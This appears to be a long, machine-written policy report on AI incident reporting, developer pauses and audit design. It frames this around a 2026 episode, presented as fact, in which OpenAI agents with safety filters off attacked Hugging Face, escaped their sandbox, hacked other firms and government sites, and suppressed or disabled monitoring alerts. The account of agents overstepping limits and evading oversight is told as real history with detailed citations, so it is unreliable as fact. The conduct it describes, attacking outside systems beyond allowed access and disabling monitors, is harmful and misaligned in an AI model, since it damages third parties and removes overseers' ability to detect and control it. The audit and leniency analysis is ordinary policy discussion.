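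Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test of the models' hacking skills. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out attacks. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the dates.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 to 13 | The attack reaches its height |
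| 16 | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected its own data |
| 19 | An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |

Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and shut it down without help. OpenAI later admitted that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

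In most of the models in this report, including those of voluntary disclosure, a firm knows whether it has complied. But even an honest developer can't report what its AI systems are doing if it can't see it.

Another problem is that reporting deadlines start only once the developer learns of an incident. California allows 15 days from when the developer discovers the incident, and New York allows 72 hours from when it determines that one occurred or learns enough to have reasonable grounds to believe so. A developer that monitors its models poorly will therefore have fewer incidents to report. Unless someone checks the monitoring, these laws give companies a small reason to look less carefully.

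California's SB 53 didn't apply because it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. At a hearing on August 10, an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services said the attack hadn't met the threshold for a report. The committee's chair said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

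### What disclosure led to

Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also entered outside systems. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. OpenAI kept finding more cases, and in late September it disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

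The subpoena came the following week. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public about the safety of its testing and of creating a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) also reports that 15 other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack, and that the Federal Trade Commission has begun investigating the whole industry.

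Some of California's evidence against OpenAI came from the company itself. OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also cites the company's October report that agents working inside it could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A developer reading the complaint could reasonably conclude that whatever it admits may later appear in court.

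Disclosure alone doesn't seem to be enough to get a developer sued in California. The state's suit against OpenAI doesn't name Anthropic, Meta or Google, although they had disclosed incidents of their own. OpenAI concludes from the same comparison that the state has singled it out for a problem every major AI company has found. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public and leaving detailed questions unanswered, whereas OpenAI says it has briefed his office several times. Even if OpenAI had said nothing, its role might have come out, because Hugging Face had already announced the breach.

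According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the two named OpenAI entities would pay only $400,000 between them. A court could instead count violations by the number of people misled, which would make the total much larger. The state's other demands matter more than the fines. It wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a judge to order changes in how the company works. No court has ruled on any of this yet.

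Demands for more oversight also followed. Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless third parties oversee it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. METR had by then documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers, and it called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants these researchers to be able to run the models and study the training data, which is far more access than METR had in August.

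Nobody offered leniency in return for disclosure. OpenAI avoided a fine under SB 53 because of how legislators had defined an incident, and it would also have avoided the fine by staying silent. By contrast, the Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy specifies in advance which penalties a firm can avoid by reporting its own violations.

The fine under SB 53 does little by itself to make reporting attractive. Suppose a developer has an incident that the law covers, and there is a one in ten chance of outsiders finding out. If the developer keeps quiet, its expected fine is at most $100,000. Reporting is cheaper only if the developer expects it to cost less than that in lawyers, lost customers and new restrictions. This calculation leaves out the damage from being caught in a cover-up, which could be far larger than the fine, and the law's protection for whistleblowers, which makes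 a cover-up riskier.

California has tried to reduce the fear of leaks. Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from the state's public records law, and officials must consider the risk to trade secrets before they share a report. But the statute lets them share reports with other state agencies and the federal government, and one of those officials is the attorney general, who can sue developers. American pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which can't punish them, but AI developers have no comparable body to report to.

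So far, the fear of sanctions hasn't stopped the companies from disclosing incidents. Google's incident and OpenAI's later ones became public after Bonta had said he was investigating. But the disclosures were incomplete. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company hadn't disclosed. OpenAI also reported 80 incidents to Bonta's office, while METR had documented only 44 across all developers. The two counts may use different definitions, but the gap suggests that the public has heard about only some of the cases. The lawsuit is less than three weeks old, so it is too early to tell whether developers will now disclose less.

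### Pauses under the company's own rules

In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. Its critics had doubted that a leading developer would do so.

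OpenAI cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence about an unreleased model called Astra as its reasons. The company's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules on dangerous capabilities, committed it to pause development if a model reached a "Critical" level of hacking ability, and Astra might have reached that level.

The pause is evidence that a developer can keep a costly promise without a regulator to enforce it. During the pause, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly and began to monitor far more of what its models did. Staff must now stop an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, which is more than a company would need to spend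 if it only wanted good publicity.

Even so, OpenAI decided for itself whether Astra had reached the threshold, how long to stop and when the new safeguards were good enough. It was also rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Updating old rules after a serious failure is sensible, but a promise restrains a company less if the company can change it when it becomes hard to keep. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, had recently found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause.

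The August measures didn't prevent another failure. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In its November statement *Managing frontier AI risk*, it said frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds.

Anthropic said in August that it didn't need such a pause because its safeguards prevent the behaviour that would require one. That may be true, or Anthropic may accept more risk than OpenAI does. In either case, an outsider would see a company that keeps training. Anthropic's models had entered outside systems too, which is a reason for doubt, though it doesn't show that a pause would have helped.

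### The developers' complaints

Developers have their own reasons to distrust the people who check them. The first section covered leaks, political motives and the June order that led Anthropic to shut down two models. Another complaint is that the rules conflict. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* describes the law as one more state standard in a patchwork.

The safety laws mostly add to each other's requirements, so developers can obey them all, though doing so costs money. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets the ordinary deadlines in both New York and California. New York also adopted some of California's key definitions, and OpenAI covers both California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act with a single document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

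Competition law may make developers' position more difficult. The accord commits its signatories to meet regularly and set common standards, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns could raise antitrust concerns. It also reports that plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement among AI companies to slow development. A developer might therefore be sued both for moving too fast and for agreeing with rivals to slow down.

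Developers can also be suspicious of their critics. During its legal dispute with Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas to groups that had criticised it, including Encode, which had helped draft SB 53. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that the company wanted to know whether competitors were behind the groups. Encode's Nathan Calvin denied any link to Musk and called the subpoena intimidation, because it also demanded his communications with lawmakers about the bill. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, said publicly that the company had a legitimate reason to join debates on regulation but should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". The subpoenas gave supporters of regulation a new reason to distrust OpenAI.

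This history affected how people received OpenAI's August 21 request that California extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. The change would have covered the Hugging Face attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* recalls that OpenAI had opposed the state's first safety bill and supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it. Some commentators saw the request as a way for OpenAI to advertise how powerful its models were.

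A simpler explanation for OpenAI's request doesn't require much trust in the company. A company that has already disclosed its failures gains if the law makes its rivals disclose theirs. The request could be self-interested and still be good policy. A regulator that dismissed every proposal from a developer it distrusts would miss cases like this one, where the developer's interest matches the public's.

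### How well the inspection models fit

Two assumptions of the repeated games hold fairly well. There are few large developers, and they expect to deal with the same states and evaluators for years. Myrow suggests that a court order against OpenAI could send a signal to its rivals, as a fine on one paper mill did to neighbouring mills.

The models also assume that both sides know what counts as a violation. Under the accord, the companies are to write the standards themselves. RAISE lets New York fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own safety framework, so a developer can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. The law requires frameworks to cover certain subjects, such as how the company assesses catastrophic risks and secures its models, but two companies' frameworks could differ greatly and still comply.

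Inspection games also fit this case poorly because they assume that the firm chooses whether to violate. OpenAI chose how carefully to contain and monitor its models, but it didn't choose the attack on Hugging Face, which the models carried out. The attack is therefore closer to the leaking tank in Stafford's model of self-reporting than to deliberate dumping. Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable, which would make the careless containment the violation. If the courts agree, a penalty could still deter, but only by leading developers to spend more on safeguards. Inspectors would then need to examine those safeguards before anything goes wrong, and neither SB 53 nor RAISE gives them that access.

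There is no stable regulator either. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, as Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety* describes. In June 2026 his administration asked for early access to new models, and in September it endorsed what he called self-policing. In October he created another federal group, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Congress is considering a bill that would cover much of what the accord and the state laws cover, and California has proposed stricter rules.

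The third section's example of permanent retaliation illustrates how much this instability could matter. Suppose a developer has a discount factor of 0.9, which is enough for it to comply with a stable law even if the regulator catches only 20% of violations. If the developer thinks there is a 30% chance each year that Washington will override the law, its effective discount factor falls to 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. The regulator would then have to catch about 59% of violations to keep it compliant.

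## Proposed audit rules for AI developers, tested against the evidence

In the last example, a regulator had to catch about 59% of violations each year to keep a developer compliant under an unstable law. Auditors of AI developers probably catch a much smaller share today, because they see only part of what a developer does. The most ambitious proposals would therefore let auditors see more.

### Four levels of assurance

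Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how little the auditor has to take on trust. The costs in the table are their own very uncertain estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, through ordinary queries, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
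| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some internals of key systems, company records, staff from several departments | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Everything relevant, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of yet |

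At level 1, the auditor mostly accepts the company's statements. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. This can expose carelessness or selective reporting, but both levels rely on the company not actively deceiving the auditor. Neither would do much to reassure someone who suspects a developer of hiding a model. They could still be useful in a case like the Hugging Face attack, where OpenAI's monitoring was weak but the company wasn't hiding the weakness. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the leading ones.

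In January 2026 they judged that levels 3 and 4 weren't yet feasible. These levels require an auditor to establish that the company has left out nothing important, which is hard because some serious acts, such as copying a model onto a USB stick, leave few traces. One proposed method is to account for all of a company's computing power, which limits how large a hidden model could be. But if a company with 100,000 chips can't account for 2% of their use over a year, the missing computing equals a month's work by 24,000 chips.

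Secrecy is another obstacle, because records that would prove compliance may also reveal how the company builds its models. Researchers have tested tools that let an auditor run checks without either side revealing its data to the other, but only on small models outside commercial use. Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon.

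A less technical approach is to put auditors inside the company. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access to the company's systems as its own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits, so the access falls short of level 3. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors or competitors if the company published it, so outsiders have to rely on evaluators who have seen it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September, but Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's November agreements don't provide it.

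### More audits or better ones

Suppose a developer has 20 safety controls, such as filters on dangerous requests and alarms on its internal systems, and one of them is faulty. An auditor inspects 8 controls at random and has a 0.8 chance of spotting the fault if the faulty control is among them. The audit then catches the fault with probability 8/20 × 0.8 = 0.32. Three audits all miss it with probability 0.68³, or 0.31, so at least one catches it with probability 0.69. The table compares other ways to improve on a single audit.

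| Controls inspected per audit | Chance of spotting the fault in a faulty control | Caught by one audit | Caught within three audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

Making the auditor perfect at spotting faults raises a single audit's chance of catching the fault by only 8 percentage points, because 12 controls still go unchecked. Adding two more audits raises it by 37 points. But one audit of 16 controls is more likely to catch the fault than two audits of 8, which catch it with probability 0.54, because random selections overlap. The broad audit also finds the fault sooner. With separate audits, though, later ones can catch faults that didn't exist at the time of the first. Either three audits of 8 controls within a year or one audit of 16 would exceed the 59% in the last section's example, provided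 the fault lasts that long.

An auditor could avoid overlap by rotating through all 20 controls before repeating any. Three audits would then catch the fault with probability 0.83. But a developer that knew this could safely neglect a control just after its inspection. Rotation is better against accidental faults and random selection against deliberate ones, so an auditor could rotate through most controls and choose a few at random.

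The calculation also assumes that an auditor who misses a fault once might spot it next time. Suppose instead that the auditor's methods always reveal four out of five kinds of fault and never reveal the fifth. The chance of success is still 0.32 with one audit, but it rises to only 0.63 with three and can never exceed 0.80, however many audits take place. A second auditor with different methods would then help more than another audit by the first.

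Blind spots like this are likely in AI. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative about a model outside the test settings. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief AI adviser, goes further, calling outside assessments "pseudoscience", according to Eastland. The criticism is partly fair for tests that try to predict a model's behaviour, but much less so for checks on whether a company's alarms cover all of its internal systems, because an auditor can observe that coverage directly.

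A detection rate can also be too high. In Bova and colleagues' model of private regulators, regulators slow down any unsafe company they catch, and companies that skip precautions develop useful products faster. With one set of payoffs, a detection rate of about 0.6 was best for society. Higher rates made companies cautious even when the risk was small enough to be worth taking. The best rate depends on the assumed benefits and harms, and anyone who expects worse disasters would want a higher one. This trade-off explains why people who think the risks are small object to strict audits even when the audits work.

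### Conclusions that expire

An audit that takes months may describe a system that no longer exists by the time the auditor finishes. In Achim and Knoepfle's model, if a firm's condition changes about once a month, a clean inspection supports trust for only about nine days. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that each conclusion state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. If any of those conditions changed significantly, the certificate would be downgraded or lapse until the auditor reviewed the change.

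They also suggest checking some things more often than others. An auditor might review a company's decision-making once or twice a year, review each training run or release when it happens, and use software to monitor the model's behaviour continuously. This would save money, since a company's management structure changes more slowly than its models.

It is hard to decide which changes should void the certificate, and the field has no agreed answer. If every update voids it, a developer has a reason to delay safety fixes as well as risky changes, but if only large updates count, the developer can split a large update into small ones. The rule also needs a consequence for letting an audit expire. Under the White House accord, a company whose audit had expired could carry on as before, so expiry would affect it only if customers, insurers or regulators cared.

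Reviews triggered by a release come too late for some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version of a model couldn't have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier. Apollo was preparing to work as an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the attack did happen during an internal test. A rule could instead require a review before a developer first uses a powerful model internally. Reviews triggered by incidents depend on somebody noticing the incident, which OpenAI at first failed to do.

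Unannounced checks would stop a developer from preparing for a visit. In theory, they also let a regulator make far fewer visits than a fixed schedule requires, if it can commit to carrying them out. They are difficult for outsiders because access to a secure system usually takes time to arrange, and requesting it warns the developer. Embedded auditors already have access, so they can choose what to examine without telling anyone. But they work beside the people they are checking, which makes their independence more important.

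### Choosing and paying the auditor

In Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly under rules that included random assignment and payment from a central fund. Brundage and colleagues want the AI industry to make progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to developers paying for their own audits. They don't recommend a particular alternative because there is little evidence on which would work, but they suggest that the money could come from insurers, regulators, large customers or an industry-wide levy.

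The cost would be small for the largest developers. A developer with yearly revenue of $10 billion could fund a $1 million audit through a levy of 0.01% of revenue. The same audit would cost a start-up with revenue of $5 million a fifth of its revenue, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some small companies might abandon products because of such costs. A levy based on revenue would reduce this problem.

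Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate audits. However, an insurer can't lose more than it has, so it has less reason to investigate the risk of a disaster that would bankrupt it. Brundage and colleagues also expect insurance to work better for ordinary failures of AI products than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

Assigning auditors at random would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, because AI auditors are scarce and specialise in different risks. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist organisations employed only a few hundred people to evaluate frontier models. Apollo mainly studies deception by models, while the nonprofit SecureBio studies biological risks. A public body could assign a lead auditor, who would then hire specialists. Many of the experts own shares in AI companies. The proposed rule would therefore ban lead auditors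 from directly owning shares in the company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs.

Financial rules don't remove auditors' friendships with people at the companies they audit. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke its access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't send its supervisors away.

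Anthropic published its terms a month after this criticism, and they address part of it. The company can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what they cover. So METR has considerable freedom to criticise Anthropic while it has access, but no guarantee of keeping that access, though a law could provide one.

California now regulates AI auditors but doesn't yet require audits. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, anyone who audits compliance with the state's AI laws must register from 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit within the past 12 months. In CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, the registration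 law's sponsor says that industry can't be left to "grade its own homework".

A company that chooses to have an audit may reduce its legal liability for harm, which encourages it to invite auditors in but also gives it a reason to look for an easy audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad liability shield in return for shallow audits would make almost everyone worse off. Governor Gavin Newsom's September order, described in Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), asked experts for advice on stronger rules. One would make frontier developers host state-approved verification organisations, and another would have those organisations set the standard for checking the safety reports that developers already file.

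### A body that audits auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modelled on the American accounting oversight board. It would set standards, accredit auditors and inspect their work, and it could fine them or withdraw their accreditation. An auditor who wanted to please a developer would then risk losing every other client too. Evidence from accounting supports this idea, since audits improved after the accounting board began its inspections.

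One way to inspect an audit is to have a second auditor repeat it with the same access. In Gujarat, engineers could repeat a pollution reading in a single visit, but repeating a level 2 AI audit in full might cost another $1 million. The oversight body could repeat a random sample of the tests instead. The developer would have to keep a copy of the exact system the first auditor examined.

The AI industry, the auditors or a government could capture such a body. Brundage and colleagues would give people from outside the AI and auditing industries a large share of the seats on its board. They would also let several governments appoint and remove members, so that no single government could control it. The Securities and Exchange Commission's recent overhaul of the accounting board suggests that government capture is a real danger.

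But the American government seems unlikely to let foreign governments help oversee auditors who handle its companies' most sensitive technology. Eastland reports that Trump officials were already suspicious of evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters try to do the most good they can and generally favour slower AI development. A government with these suspicions would probably want to choose the overseers itself, and critics of AI developers would then distrust the overseers.

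### Protection for candour

Legal *safe harbours* protect people from certain penalties if they follow set rules. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours that would mainly protect auditors and outside researchers. An auditor has far less money than a large developer and might turn down risky work for fear of a lawsuit. Researchers who test a model for dangerous behaviour can lose their accounts for breaking the terms of use. The safe harbours would protect against both lawsuits and account bans, but only for people who test in good faith and handle what they find responsibly. Developers could promise most of this by contract without waiting for a law.

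Employees need protection too, since auditors depend on them to point out problems. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. California's SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, as the National Law Review explains, but auditors also need to hear about smaller faults. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would help if employees trust that what they say will stay private.

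None of this gives a developer a reason to report itself. A reduced penalty could, but only if audits are likely enough to catch hidden faults. Suppose the fine for a hidden fault is $1 million. If the developer expects auditors to catch the fault with probability 0.32, it will report only if reporting costs less than $320,000. At a probability of 0.69, the limit is $690,000. The cost of reporting includes lawsuits and restrictions from other authorities, which the regulator offering the reduction can't waive. A federal law could bind the states to the reduction as well, though states that want to sue developers would resist it.

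Leniency could also reward developers for careless monitoring if penalties are small even when an outsider forces them to look for faults. The Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy limits this problem by reserving its largest penalty reductions for firms that find a fault through their own systematic checks. A similar rule for AI developers could require an auditor to approve their monitoring in advance.

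Confidentiality can make developers more open with auditors, but a secret penalty can't deter other firms the way fines on some American paper mills deterred others. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. Rivals could then learn what the auditor found while technical secrets stay private.

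More audits also mean more mistaken findings. If each audit has a 5% chance of wrongly finding fault with a compliant developer, three audits have a 14% chance of doing so at least once. Suppose an appeal corrects four out of five mistaken findings but also wrongly overturns one correct finding in ten. The chance that a mistaken finding survives appeal over three audits is then 3%, while the chance of catching a real fault falls only from 69% to 64%. Appeals are therefore worthwhile if they are quick. To prevent developers from using appeals to soften or delay a report, Brundage and colleagues would limit developers' comments to set stages, record them, and send unresolved disputes to an arbitrator. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst about what it was withholding.

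### Rules that outlast a government

Developers will work to build a good record only if they expect someone to keep checking it. The accord gives them little reason to expect this. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal weight, and few of the companies that FedScoop asked in 2024 clearly stood by their earlier promises to President Biden. The accord suggests that it may make sense to turn its recommendations into law later.

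A law would last longer, but any detailed technical rules in it might soon be out of date, since official standards take years to revise and AI models change within months. Legislators could specify what developers need to predict, such as auditors' right of access and the minimum number of audits, and let auditors choose the tests. Opponents of regulation would still object to the minimum, and Trump has rejected calls for new safety rules.

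Stable funding would protect that minimum. A levy is safer than a yearly grant from the legislature, but only if officials can't hold back the money or cut the auditing body's budget. Guaranteeing a few audits even in the worst year would also help avoid Lukyanov's capacity trap.

The regulator also needs to show that it is still inspecting. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public website listing each developer's safety policies, its lead auditor and the latest conclusions. Because there are so few large developers, the site could give the date and scope of each completed audit instead of an average inspection rate. Dates alone would encourage quick, shallow audits, so the site should also state each audit's assurance level. It should not give the dates of future audits, because developers could then prepare for them.

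If legislators won't act, governments could refuse to buy AI systems from developers that haven't had an audit. This makes a good record valuable without fines or the need for the regulator to win a court case. But it has no effect on developers that don't sell to governments, and a new administration could drop the requirement as easily as the old one introduced it.
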